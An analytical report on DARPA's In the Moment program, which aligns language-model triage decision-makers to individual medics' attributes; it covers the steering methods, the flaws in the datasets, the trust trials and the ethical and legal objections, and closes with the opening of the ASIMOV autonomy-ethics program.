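DARPA borrowed an idea from medical imaging. Radiologists often disagree about where an organ ends, so researchers compare a program's outline with the range of outlines that experts draw. If the program's outline falls within that range, they consider the program comparable to a human. DARPA planned to give trusted people and AI systems the same triage scenarios and see where the AI's choices fell among the people's.

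The program's later methods mostly have the narrower aim of matching one chosen person. An AI whose choices fall within the experts' range is probably acceptable to the profession, but one that matches a single medic may not be, since that medic could be an outlier.

### Teams and phases

DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023) named the teams for the program's four technical areas in June 2023:

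| Work | Teams |
|---|---|
| Identify decision-maker attributes and measure them in people | Raytheon BBN Technologies; Soar Technology |
| Build AI decision-makers that match those attributes | Kitware; Parallax Advanced Research |
| Design and run the evaluation | CACI International |
| Advise on law, ethics and military policy | University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security; Institute for Defense Analyses |

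Kitware, a software company in New York State, announced that its contract was worth $11.5 million over several years (Kitware, 2023). A separate company, CACI, would now put the different AI systems through the same scenarios, which was an improvement on Explainable AI.

DARPA planned a 24-month first phase on triage in small units and an 18-month second phase on mass-casualty events, with a possible third phase to prepare the technology for a military user. According to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the second phase began in April 2025 and added cybersecurity, where a defender may have to weigh keeping data secret against keeping a system running. The AI also had to match several attributes at once.

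The program measured success by whether people would delegate decisions to an AI. In *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, Turek (2024) defined trust as a person's willingness to hand difficult decisions to an algorithm and explained that the program sought a numerical alignment score as a basis for appropriate trust. According to Kitware, a goal for the second phase is to raise the preference for aligned over unaligned AI from 60% to 85%. CACI's trials with medics tested whether the score predicts such preferences.

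### From a person's choices to a target

The program's approach has five steps:

1. **Find the attributes.** Researchers look for measurable tendencies that differ between experts, using psychology and interviews with people who do triage.
2. **Measure a person.** The person works through scenarios that set one consideration against another, and their choices give a score on each attribute.
3. **Set an alignment target.** This is the set of scores that the AI has to match. It can come from a real person, or researchers can make it up for a test.
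4. **Steer the AI.** The AI gets a new scenario and the target, and picks an option.
5. **Score the match.** Evaluators compare the AI's choices with those of the person or with the target.

Suppose a medic must choose between two equally injured patients in each of ten scenarios, and one patient in each pair is from the medic's own unit. If the medic chooses the patient from their unit eight times, a simple scoring rule would put their preference for their own unit at 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

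The evaluation team's slides define the four attributes of the program's later tests. As McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, describe them, they are:

- **Merit focus:** how far someone prioritizes patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
- **Affiliation focus:** how far someone prioritizes patients by how closely they are connected to the person's own military unit.
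- **Personal safety:** how far someone puts their own safety first when triage is dangerous.
- **Search or stay:** how far someone prioritizes looking for more casualties over treating the patients they already have.

The program's first public dataset used a different list. Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, tested six attributes, three of which have a rough counterpart among the later four:

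| Attribute in 2024 | A person who scores high | Closest later attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Moral desert | favors patients who behaved well or were not to blame | merit focus |
| Fairness | ignores patients' group, identity and past actions | affiliation focus, reversed |
| Continuing care | stays with current patients | search or stay, reversed |
| Protocol focus | follows the rules even when this seems wasteful | none |
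| Risk aversion | prefers predictable outcomes | none |
| Utilitarianism | tries to do the most good for the whole group | none |

The later list added personal safety and has less overlap. By the 2024 definitions, a medic who favors blameless patients scores high on moral desert and necessarily low on fairness, because fairness rules out considering past actions. Each later attribute concerns one concrete choice, which makes it easier to test, but none measures how much a medic cares about saving the most lives, which many people would consider the main question in triage.

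DARPA did not regard the list as settled and was still looking for attributes that predict trust two years after the research began. The agency wrote "We need to understand what to align to" in its *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), a document for small companies bidding on related work.

### Steering a model with prompts and votes

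The dataset by Hu and colleagues contains 62 scenarios, which cognitive scientists wrote to bring out high or low values of an attribute. In one, an ambulance worker loads a wounded man and then learns that he is an armed robber. The store clerk whom the robber shot is still inside the store, in equally serious condition, and the ambulance has room for only one patient. Driving off with the robber counts as high on the attribute "continuing care", and swapping him for the clerk counts as low.

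The researchers steered a language model with two prompts for each attribute. Both define the attribute, but one instructs the model to decide like someone who scores high on it and the other like someone who scores low. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives the number of its choice. This requires no training, so a user can change the target at any time.

A model's answers vary from one run to the next, and a common remedy is to ask several times and take the majority answer. Hu and colleagues changed this into what they call weighted self-consistency. They took five answers from the prompt that matched the target and five from the opposite prompt, and counted the opposite ones as votes against. The score of an option $c$ is

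$$V(c) = n_{\text{target}}(c) - n_{\text{opposite}}(c)$$

where each $n$ is the number of times that prompt led the model to choose $c$. Suppose the target is "low" and the answers are as follows:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Low prompt (votes for) | 3 | 2 |
| High prompt (votes against) | 5 | 0 |
| **Weighted total** | **−2** | **+2** |

A plain vote among the low prompt's answers gives A, by three to two, but the weighted vote gives B. Choosing B makes sense if the model leans toward A regardless of its instructions, because the low prompt's only effect was to move two answers to B.

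The researchers measured accuracy separately for high targets ($H$) and low targets ($L$) and combined the two in an $F_1$ score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2HL}{H + L}$$

A model that always picks the "high" option gets 100% on high targets and 0% on low ones, so its score is 0. The models date from 2023, and the results are now mainly of historical interest:

| Model | No steering | Prompt only | Prompt and weighted vote |
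|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 43.8 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.1 | 63.0 | 81.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 45.9 | 56.8 | 73.9 |
| Falcon 7B | 41.3 | 42.1 | 42.4 |

Steering nearly doubled the best model's score but barely improved Falcon's, possibly because of how Falcon handles the part of the prompt that held the instructions. The gain from voting came entirely from the votes against, which were answers generated with the opposite prompt. With five answers from the matching prompt alone, Llama 2 13B scored 79.5% on high targets and 75.8% on low ones, about the same as with a single answer. Adding five answers from the opposite prompt raised these scores to 83.0% and 86.4%.

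The weighted vote has a serious weakness outside such a test. In the example above, the model chose A in eight of ten answers, and the method still picked B. That is fine when a scenario is written so that one option is "high" and the other "low". In a real emergency, the model may favor A under both prompts because A is better medicine, but the method would treat that preference the same way it treats bias.

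With only two options, the method also gives opposite answers for high and low targets unless the vote is tied. If the high prompt produces A more often than the low prompt does, the high target gets A and the low target gets B. Medics with very different values will often agree about a particular patient, but the method cannot represent that agreement.

### Rating the options and measuring the distance

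In Kitware's next method, the language model no longer makes the final choice. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this method few-shot comparative regression. "Few-shot" means the prompt includes a few worked examples, and "regression" means the model predicts a number.

The model gets a question, all the possible answers and the definition of one attribute. It also gets the five most similar questions from a training set, with the correct ratings. It then writes a sentence of reasoning about each answer and rates it from 0 to 100 on that attribute. The program repeats this for every attribute, rescales the ratings to between 0 and 1, and picks the answer closest to the target:

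$$d(x, t) = \sqrt{\sum_{k} (x_k - t_k)^2}$$

Here $x_k$ is the answer's rating on attribute $k$ and $t_k$ is the target value. Take a medic with a merit focus of 0.8 and an affiliation focus of 0.2, and two options with these invented ratings:

| | Merit focus | Affiliation focus | Distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
| Option A | 0.9 | 0.7 | $\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.5^2} = 0.51$ |
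| Option B | 0.5 | 0.3 | $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.1^2} = 0.32$ |

The program picks B. Option A fits the medic's merit focus better, but it favors the medic's own unit far too much.

This method has practical advantages over voting. Once the model has rated the options, a user can switch to another medic's target without running the model again. A user can also see exactly which ratings determined the choice, as with the reward bars in Oregon State's tank game. The ratings explain the choice because it is calculated from them, but the sentence accompanying each rating may not give the real reason for that rating.

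Adams and colleagues did not test the method on triage. They adapted two public datasets. One contains moral questions from the website Reddit with chatbot answers, which crowdworkers had labeled for six values such as care, loyalty and authority. The other contains pairs of chatbot answers that people had rated on five qualities, including helpfulness and length. The researchers drew up 60 targets for the moral questions and 50 for the answer pairs, covering anything from a single attribute to all of them, and measured how often each method picked the answer closest to the target:

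| Dataset | Model | Prompting | Comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral questions | Llama 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral questions | Llama 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Answer quality | Llama 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Answer quality | Llama 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

Comparative regression scored highest every time, but most of these results are not far above chance, since guessing would score 50% on the pairs in the answer-quality data. They are also much lower than the 2024 triage scores, probably because the targets are more precise. It is easier to tell an answer that shows a lot of care from one that shows none than to find the answer closest to moderate care, low loyalty and fairly high authority.

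Adding worked examples to ordinary prompting hardly changed its accuracy, so the method's advantage seems to come from rating the options before comparing them. With repeated sampling, the method took the small Llama model about 221 seconds per moral question on one graphics card, compared with 11 seconds for ordinary prompting. A medic could not wait that long, though faster hardware would help.

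Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes a triage system that separates rating from choosing in the same way. Kitware tested the system on patients generated by physiological simulation. The evaluation team's triage results are more encouraging than those on the public datasets. McVay and colleagues report that aligned AI matched its targets significantly better than unaligned AI on all four attributes, several made-up pairs of attributes, and four-attribute targets taken from real participants. The advantage held with different language models, including Mistral and DeepSeek.

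### The ALIGN software

Kitware put its methods into an open-source package for comparing them. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in which a user picks a set of scenarios, a language model, a steering method and a target, and sees the results of two configurations side by side. To add a method, a developer writes one function that takes a scenario, the options and a target, and returns a choice.

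In one example, a car has hit a thief and a person who was trying to stop the thief. The unsteered model treats the thief first because the thief's injuries are worse. When steered toward high moral desert, the model treats the other person first and cites that person's greater "moral merit".

Ravichandran and colleagues also used the package to test newer models on the 2024 triage scenarios. With a single steering prompt and no voting, four general-purpose models averaged between 65.7% and 75.3%. Size made little difference, since a model with 70 billion parameters scored 74.1% and one with 7 billion scored 75.0%. The best result, 82.6%, came from Kaleido, a model that researchers outside the program had trained to judge whether a statement supports or opposes a given value. Kaleido wasn't built for triage, but it did better than the general-purpose models did with prompts written for triage.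 It did no better than Llama 2 13B had with the weighted vote.

The researchers acknowledged that they had aligned models to only one attribute at a time, with a fixed list of options, and had not connected alignment to any clinical outcome. They also did not know whether the attributes would apply in other fields, or how easy it would be to infer them for a new user.

### Problems with the test questions

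The "correct" answers in the 2024 dataset are labels that each scenario's writer assigned and at least one other researcher reviewed. Hu and colleagues wanted the labels to be obvious to anyone who knew the definitions. A high score therefore shows that a model can recognize which option the writer meant as the fair or cautious one. That ability is necessary for imitating a medic but far from sufficient.

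Some labels are also debatable. In one scenario, six casualties arrive. The user can treat three and leave three to an inexperienced colleague, or work with the colleague to treat all six. The first plan gives three patients a high chance of survival and three a low one, while the second gives all six a moderate chance. The dataset labels the first plan "high risk aversion".

If the chances are 90%, 10% and 50%, both plans save three people on average. If the patients' outcomes are also independent, the number of survivors has a standard deviation of 0.73 under the first plan and 1.22 under the second, so the first is more predictable. But a medic might well choose the second as the cautious option because it doesn't leave anyone with a 10% chance of surviving, and the dataset would record that medic as a risk-taker.

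The prompts have similar problems. The prompt for low risk aversion tells the model it may prefer a "superior expected outcome, even if the total expected value is lower", which is close to a contradiction. Hu and colleagues found that risk aversion was one of the harder attributes to align a model to, and this wording may be part of the reason.

*DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from another team in the program, reports "frequent alignment errors" in the original 62 scenarios. The team therefore revised the dataset by having GPT-4o write ten variations on each scenario and selecting the best 200 by hand. The new test is larger, but it mostly reflects a single language model's portrayal of triage.

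The new scenarios exposed a strong bias toward "high" answers. Without steering, GPT-4o chose the high option 85.5% of the time. When Chen and colleagues prompted it to aim low, it chose the low option only 22.0% of the time, or 47.0% if it reasoned step by step first. Their method raised the low-option rate to 68.0% by having the model list the relevant facts, weight each by its relevance to the target, discard the minor ones and add up the rest. They did not test the weighted vote, which was designed to cancel this kind of bias.

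The original dataset is also very small. Only three of its scenarios test protocol focus. Each has a high and a low target, so a model gives six answers. One answer moves its score by almost 17 percentage points, and Kaleido's perfect score on protocol focus means it got six answers right. Fairness has six scenarios and risk aversion has eight, and Hu and colleagues warn that results for all three attributes may be less reliable.

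### Can a few numbers stand for a person?

Even with perfect labels, a score leaves out much of how a person decides. The medic who chose their own unit's patient in eight of ten scenarios got a 0.8. If one option in each scenario rates 1 on affiliation and the other 0, the distance rule picks the first every time, because 0.8 is closer to 1. The AI therefore never makes the medic's two exceptions, which may have been the cases where the medic noticed something important. For a medic with a score of 0.5, the two options are equally close, and the rule can't choose between them. Adams and colleagues left such ties out of their accuracy figures.

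Middling values also caused problems in a program experiment on choosing health insurance. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, compared the weighted vote with an older style of AI that Parallax researchers and others had developed for combat triage. The older system keeps a library of past decisions. For each option in a new case, it finds the most similar past decisions and averages their attribute values. It then picks the option whose average is closest to the target.

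The targets were three imaginary customers, with risk tolerances of 0, 0.5 and 1. Overall accuracy was 89.2% for both the older system and GPT-4, and 89.5% for GPT-5. The language models were nearly perfect on the two extreme customers but weaker than the older system on the middle one. Mainali and colleagues suggest that moderate risk tolerance is hard to put into words without borrowing from the descriptions of the extremes. The older system works with numbers, so it could target 0.4 or 0.6 just as easily.

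The older system has the disadvantage of needing examples. It had 5,000 for this test, while the language models had none. Few fields have thousands of labeled decisions, and triage does not. In 2023 Turek said that triage would probably need methods that did not rely mainly on training data, which he called "notoriously brittle". Language models only partly meet that requirement, because they need no triage data but depend on an enormous amount of other text.

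Matching a real clinician, with no attributes in between, turned out to be much harder. Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, made 200 choices between pairs of invented patients who both wanted the same appointment, and asked three leading models to do the same. The models then saw 100 more of Kohane's choices as examples and tried again. Kohane measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce:

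| Model | Before examples | After examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Gemini Advanced | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.17 | 0.05 |

Two of the three models agreed with the clinician less after seeing how the clinician decided. These models are old, and the experiment used only one doctor and three runs per model, so newer models might do much better. Kohane also found far higher agreement when the patients came from groups with clearly different levels of illness. Still, the findings contrast with the program's results, for which Hu and colleagues told their models which value mattered and used scenarios built around it. Kohane's models had to infer what mattered to the doctor from cases in which age, illness, test results and medication all varied together.

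This is an argument both for and against DARPA's attributes. A short list of named values gives the model something definite to follow, and examples alone may not. Some evidence also suggests that the later attributes measure something real. McVay and colleagues report that people's scores predicted parts of their behavior in a virtual reality exercise, such as the order they treated patients in.

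But two people can make the same choice for different reasons. The ambulance worker who drives off with the robber may believe in finishing what they started, may think it wrong to judge patients, or may be following a rule. The dataset records all three as continuing care. Workers with these different reasons would make different choices if, for example, the second patient were in worse condition and the rules allowed a swap. An AI that matched a worker's earlier choices could then fail to match the worker's choice here.

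*Position* (2026) argues that alignment methods should mirror people's reasoning as well as their choices. One of its survey questions concerns an AI that allocates kidneys at an understaffed hospital. One answer option is an AI that reasons as the respondent would want to with enough time and information, and that the respondent can correct. ITM instead takes a medic's actual choices as the model to copy. A medic who favors their own unit under pressure might not want an AI to do the same.

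The steering methods also include no check on whether a target is acceptable. The 2024 prompt for low fairness instructs the model to favor patients of high social status and those from its own group, and to let its reasoning reflect its "prejudices". The researchers needed such prompts to test both ends of the scale, and they acknowledge that others could use similar methods maliciously. Anyone who deployed the system would have to decide separately whose values it may follow, and which of those values.

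## Do people trust an AI that decides as they would?

In trials for DARPA's In the Moment program, military medics tended to trust an AI more when its triage decisions resembled their own, and they usually preferred it to one that decided differently. The effect on trust was small, and the program did not test whether the AI deserved that trust. The trials also covered only the views of people who might delegate triage decisions to an AI, not those of the patients whose lives would depend on the decisions.

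### The trial with military medics

CACI, the company that ran the program's evaluation, recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division in Hawaii. Fifty-two were combat medics, and most of the rest were nurses, physician assistants or emergency medical technicians. McVay and colleagues analyzed data from 64 of the recruits and do not explain what happened to the other 11.

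Each participant first answered triage questions that measured the attributes the program studied, such as how strongly someone favors casualties from their own unit. The evaluators then picked the alignment targets closest to and furthest from that participant. The participant saw decisions from three AIs, one aligned to the close target, one aligned to the distant target, and a baseline with no target, and rated their trust in each. The evaluators also scored each AI's alignment by comparing its decisions with the participant's own. Finally, participants had to choose which AI they would rather delegate to.

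| Question | Result | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Does alignment on one attribute predict trust? | B = 0.257, p = .002, r = .22 | 189 observations, 63 people |
| Does alignment on several attributes predict trust? | B = 0.289, p < .001, r = .23 | 256 observations, 64 people |
| Does alignment predict delegation? | B = 1.01, p < .001, odds ratio = 2.75 | 256 observations |
| How often did people choose the aligned AI over the baseline? | 85% of forced choices | |

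In the first two rows, B is a slope. When the alignment score rises by one unit, trust rises by 0.257 units on average. McVay and colleagues do not give the scales, so it is hard to tell how large that increase is. The p value of .002 means that if alignment had nothing to do with trust, a result at least this strong would appear in about two of 1,000 experiments.

The correlation, r, is easier to interpret. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the share of the variation in one measure that goes along with the other:

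$$r^2 = 0.22^2 \approx 0.048$$

Alignment therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in trust. The rest comes from other factors, including how generously each person rates. If alignment and trust both follow a bell curve, about 57% of the AIs in the more aligned half would get above-average trust, compared with 43% in the less aligned half.

The odds ratio for delegation means that one more unit of alignment multiplies a participant's odds of preferring the aligned AI by 2.75. A participant with a 50% chance of preferring it, or odds of 1 to 1, would then have a 73% chance (2.75 / 3.75). The 85% is a separate result that measures how often people picked the aligned AI.

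A 5% effect on trust is compatible with an 85% preference because a forced choice records which AI someone prefers but not by how much. A medic who trusts one AI very slightly more may pick it every time. The medic also can't reject both, so the 85% does not show that medics would let either AI take over from them. Kitware has described the program's second-phase goal, which is also 85%, both as a preference and as a rate of delegation. In one account, it is the preference for aligned over baseline AI. In another, it is the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI, which would be a much bigger achievement.

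It is also unclear how much the personal match mattered. McVay and colleagues report that the gap in alignment between the aligned and baseline AI was larger than the variation in people's attribute scores. The medics may therefore have differed less from one another than the baseline differed from all of them. If so, they might have chosen an AI aligned to the average medic nearly as often, and measuring each user would be unnecessary. Offering participants an AI aligned to a colleague would test this.

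In the program's virtual reality exercise, which was freer and more realistic than the triage questions, the attribute scores predicted the order in which people treated patients, their evacuation decisions, how they tagged casualties, and how they responded when the evaluators introduced a threat. McVay and colleagues do not report how large these effects were, and the exercise did not test trust.

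### Earlier trials that found less

The program took several attempts to find a link between alignment and trust. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) describes three studies by Soar Technology and the University of Massachusetts Lowell. The first had only ten participants, who fell into distinct groups when they answered triage questions.

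A small internal test then exposed a problem with alignment targets that consist of a single number. Even when the researchers built an AI to match its target ideally, its alignment score usually came out between 0.3 and 0.5, on a scale that ends at 1. They switched to describing each person with a curve that shows how often their choices fall at each level of an attribute. To compare a person's curve $P$ with an AI's curve $Q$, they used a standard measure called the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

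$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i + q_i}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 for identical curves and 1 for curves with no overlap. Suppose a medic favors their own unit's patient in eight of ten cases. An AI that also does so in eight cases has a divergence of 0, and one that does so in two has a divergence of 0.28. Comparing curves improves on using a single score because an AI that fits the medic's curve has to make exceptions as often as the medic does, though it may still make them for the wrong patients.

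The second study tested the new method on 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics. It covered two attributes that CACI's later trial dropped: *volume of life*, which is how strongly someone tries to save the most lives, and *quality of life*, which is how strongly they favor patients likely to recover well. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either one. The researchers blamed the small number of questions, since they asked about 12 per attribute and thought an accurate profile needed 30 to 50. They also thought participants were unsure how to apply their own priorities to the scenarios.

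The third study added a score for the severity of each patient's injuries and showed participants the options the AI had turned down. Alignment now predicted trust and delegation for volume of life, but the results for quality of life were still weak. The researchers then developed a new way to score the attributes, based on the answers of a larger reference group. When they applied it to the same data, alignment was linked to trust and delegation for both attributes.

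The new scoring method may well be better, but researchers who change methods after a disappointing result are more likely to get the result they wanted. CACI's trial is more convincing because it found the effect with different attributes and new participants. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025), a journal article about triage, reports the same link.

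### Civilians and British medics

A trial with civilians found a similar effect. Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, recruited 263 people with no medical training, 218 through Reddit and 45 through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants chose between patients in four scenarios, then saw a decision-maker make either the same kind of choice or the opposite one in similar cases.

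When the decision-maker agreed with the participant, the odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as high. The correlation between alignment and trust was .15 in the Reddit group and .22 in the other, so alignment accounted for between 2% and 5% of the variation in trust. Untrained people reacted much as medics did, even though they had no expertise for the AI to match. Agreement therefore seems to raise trust whether or not the person's own judgment is sound.

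Smith and colleagues also varied whether participants saw an explanation. Those who got none trusted the decision-maker somewhat less, but the difference could easily be chance (p = .10). The study's statistical model does not support the researchers' suggestion that explanations helped most when the participant and the AI already agreed. The interaction was not significant, and the estimated drop in trust without an explanation was smaller when the two agreed.

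In October 2025, Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran its own trials with DARPA's equipment and methods at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published in March 2026, describes a procedure much like the American one. The trials measured merit focus, affiliation focus, and the quality and quantity of life, first at a desktop and then in virtual reality. Participants reviewed the decisions of a "lead medic" who was either aligned or misaligned with them, and decided whether they trusted that medic enough to delegate. The account gives no results.

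The British medics learned only afterward that the lead medic was an AI, and Cohn and colleagues did not tell their participants either. Hiding this helps isolate the effect of shared values, because opinions about AI can't interfere. But medics in the field would know they were delegating to an AI, and it is hard to predict how that would affect their choices. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions and another in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI.

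Dstl hopes that an experienced medic's principles could guide other practitioners and help them triage more people faster. But if medics trust an AI because it shares their values, as the program's findings suggest, those whose values differ from the experienced medic's should trust it less.

### Deserving trust

DARPA wrote in *When should machines decide* that it wanted AI that people would trust "and not be foolish to do so". The trials tested the first requirement, trust, which is a person's willingness to rely on a system. The second is trustworthiness, which is whether the system deserves that trust. Cohn and colleagues effectively combine the two by using the alignment score to measure trustworthiness. By that measure, an AI that perfectly copied a careless medic would be fully trustworthy to that medic.

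*How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) distinguishes a system's actual trustworthiness from people's judgment of it. In its model, people judge a system from cues, and their judgment is accurate only if the cues are relevant and people notice them and use them well. In the trials, the cues were a few decisions about patients. Those decisions are relevant to the AI's priorities but provide little evidence of whether it can recognize internal bleeding. In the model, one person's judgment also affects other people's, so a commander might approve a system because the medics trust it, without any separate evidence that it works.

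*Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making* (Bashkirova and Krpan, 2024) found that psychologists trusted an AI's triage recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when the recommendations agreed with their own expert judgment. Bashkirova and Krpan call this confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. They treat it as a problem, whereas DARPA's In the Moment program treats much the same reaction as a sign of success.

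*Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* points out that trusting a source that agrees with you is not always a bias. Suppose a medic picks the right one of two options 90% of the time. A second medic who is equally good, and whose errors are independent, will agree with the first in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while someone who guesses will agree in only 50%. A competent medic can therefore reasonably treat agreement as evidence that the other is competent too.

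This defense does not fit In the Moment very well, because it depends on there being a right answer, and the program is about decisions that may not have one. When there is no right answer, agreement shows only that the AI has the same preferences as the medic.

Matching can even remove a useful check. In the example, the two medics disagree in 18 cases out of 100, including nine of the first medic's ten errors. An AI that copied the first medic exactly would repeat all ten errors, and the medic would never see a reason to object. A defender could reply that a mass-casualty event often leaves no time for a second opinion, and that the realistic alternative may be no medic at all. That is a good argument for delegating to a competent AI, but the alignment score doesn't measure competence.

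According to *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, a rational person deciding whether to delegate should weigh the AI's values against the accuracy of its beliefs and the actions available to it. An AI that shares a medic's values but misreads vital signs may be a worse choice than one with slightly different values that reads them correctly. The paper also finds that trusting an agent with every possible problem requires nearly perfect alignment of values and complete trust in its beliefs. A match on four attributes falls far short of that standard. Yet DARPA wants In the Moment to produce a theory that predicts delegation across domains, and its current program page calls the systems "super intelligence".

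### Blame, loyalty and the rules of triage

Two of the four attributes in CACI's trial would trouble many doctors. Merit focus concerns blame, and affiliation focus concerns loyalty to one's own unit. Medical ethics generally requires treating people according to need, and so does the law of armed conflict. Under Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, only urgent medical reasons justify giving one wounded soldier priority over another. The rule also protects enemy soldiers.

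The rule does not settle every case. In Dstl's example of affiliation focus, the patients have comparable injuries, so a medic can't choose between them by medical urgency. Even then, an AI could draw lots rather than consider affiliation. The conflict with the law becomes serious when loyalty or blame outweighs need. Kitware's published method picks the option closest to a person's attribute scores, so urgency affects the final choice only if someone makes it one of the attributes.

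Critics raised related concerns from the start. The *Washington Post* reported in March 2022 that the program was supposed to remove human biases from triage (reposted by the Journal of Cyber Policy as *From WaPo*). The medical magazine Proto (2022) asked whether an autonomous AI could be the best "person" to make triage decisions. Asia Times asked whether biased training data might make an AI put some soldiers ahead of others, and who would be accountable for the resulting deaths.

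Aligning an AI to one person changes these objections. An AI with a high affiliation target favors some soldiers because someone set it to, not because of an accident in its training data. This is worse in one respect, because the program was started in the hope of removing human bias and then built a way to reproduce it. But a deliberate setting is easier to find and forbid than a hidden tendency. A commander could see a high affiliation score in the target and refuse to use it.

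The program's defenders can say that it measures a tendency without endorsing it. *Aligning to Human Decision-Makers in Military Medical Triage*, a paper from the program, states that In the Moment is "assessing whether" alignment makes people more willing to delegate. Psychologists study prejudice without approving of it, and an agency that wants to keep favoritism out of an AI must be able to detect it. This is a fair defense of the trials, but a weaker one of the second phase, which has a numerical goal for increasing people's preference for aligned AI and, according to Kitware, aims at delegation with no human overseeing the decisions.

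DARPA also made ethics part of the program. Its program page, *In the Moment*, lists embedded experts in philosophy, law and policy, and DARPA gave two organizations the job of connecting the research to policy and practice. The ICMM Center of Reference's *LILI.2024 Program* (2024) lists a talk by Daniel Trusilo on In the Moment's ethical, legal and social implications at a military medical ethics workshop. But advisers can help only if researchers act on their advice, and the published steering methods contain no rule for rejecting an unacceptable target.

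Cohn and colleagues, who work on the program, recognize this danger. They warn that an AI aligned to someone who puts great weight on quality of life might give lower priority to patients with severe disabilities. They want military doctrine to set limits that a medic's preferences cannot override.

The program's best argument is that experts disagree. Wiggins (2026), in a military ethics paper, discusses "reverse triage", in which medics in a large war would first treat the soldiers who could return to duty soonest, instead of the most urgent cases, as is usual. Supporters think that winning quickly is the best way to save the most people. An AI has to follow some policy, and a single built-in answer would impose one side's view on everyone.

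Medics sometimes disagree about what good triage requires, but sometimes they differ only because some of them fail to meet a standard they all share. For example, they may vary in how much they favor their own unit even though none of them believes they should. The attribute scores can't distinguish a considered position from a lapse, so an AI aligned to them would reproduce both. Reverse triage is also subject to the Geneva Convention, which allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment, and fitness to return to duty is not one.

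### The people who did not choose

Whether an AI should match its user depends on who bears the consequences of the decision. A customer who asks an AI to pick health insurance pays for the policy and lives with the result, so the AI should match the customer's tolerance for risk. In triage, the medic makes the choice, but the patient bears most of the consequences.

Suppose an AI matches a medic who strongly favors their own unit. The medic trusts it and delegates to it, and a casualty from another unit waits longer for treatment. In the program's terms, this is a success on both alignment and delegation. If the military then copies that medic's profile to many units, as Dstl's idea of a guiding expert might involve, the medic's favoritism affects far more patients than the medic could have treated.

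None of the trials asked people to judge the AI from the position of a possible patient. The 263 civilians were well suited to this because they had no medical training, but Smith and colleagues put them in the medic's position. Researchers could use the same scenarios, tell participants that they will be one of the casualties without saying which, and ask which AI should decide. People who prefer a loyal AI when they are the medic might want an impartial one if they could be the patient.

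Evidence from civilian medicine suggests that patients care about things other than whether an AI matches the clinician's values. In a US survey described in the University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby*, many people were comfortable with AI as a tool but not as the sole decision-maker. How well the AI performed mattered more to them than having a human involved, and they preferred systems with formal oversight. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about allocating kidneys, most participants thought a human should make the final decision. The same people might well accept an AI if they were wounded on a battlefield and the alternative was a long wait.

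Research on trust in health care tends to overlook patients, according to *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, a Swedish interview study. *An AI ethics framework for a trustworthy autonomous drone system* describes a broader approach in a British project on a drone that would help medics with battlefield triage. From the design stage onward, the team considered casualties and affected civilians as well as medics and commanders.

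McVay and colleagues list a "patient advocate" as a possible future use of In the Moment's methods. It would bring a patient's own priorities for life and treatment into medical decisions. The AI would then match the person who has to live with the outcome, but it could not settle which of two patients to treat first.

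## Can the ethics of an autonomous weapon be scored?

DARPA started the ASIMOV program in 2024 to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous weapon is to handle it. Teams linked to the program can count specific mistakes in simulation, such as marking a target for attack when civilians are nearby. Turning those counts into a grade requires value judgments, and in one published example, choosing different weights reverses the result.

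### Readiness levels and the five principles

ASIMOV stands for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values, and the acronym refers to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. In December 2024, DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, with CoVar, Kitware, Lockheed Martin, RTX's research center, Saab, Systems & Technology Research, and the University of New South Wales (UNSW). CoVar's was worth $8 million, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy* (2024). The teams build tests rather than weapons. DARPA planned two 12-month phases, the second optional.

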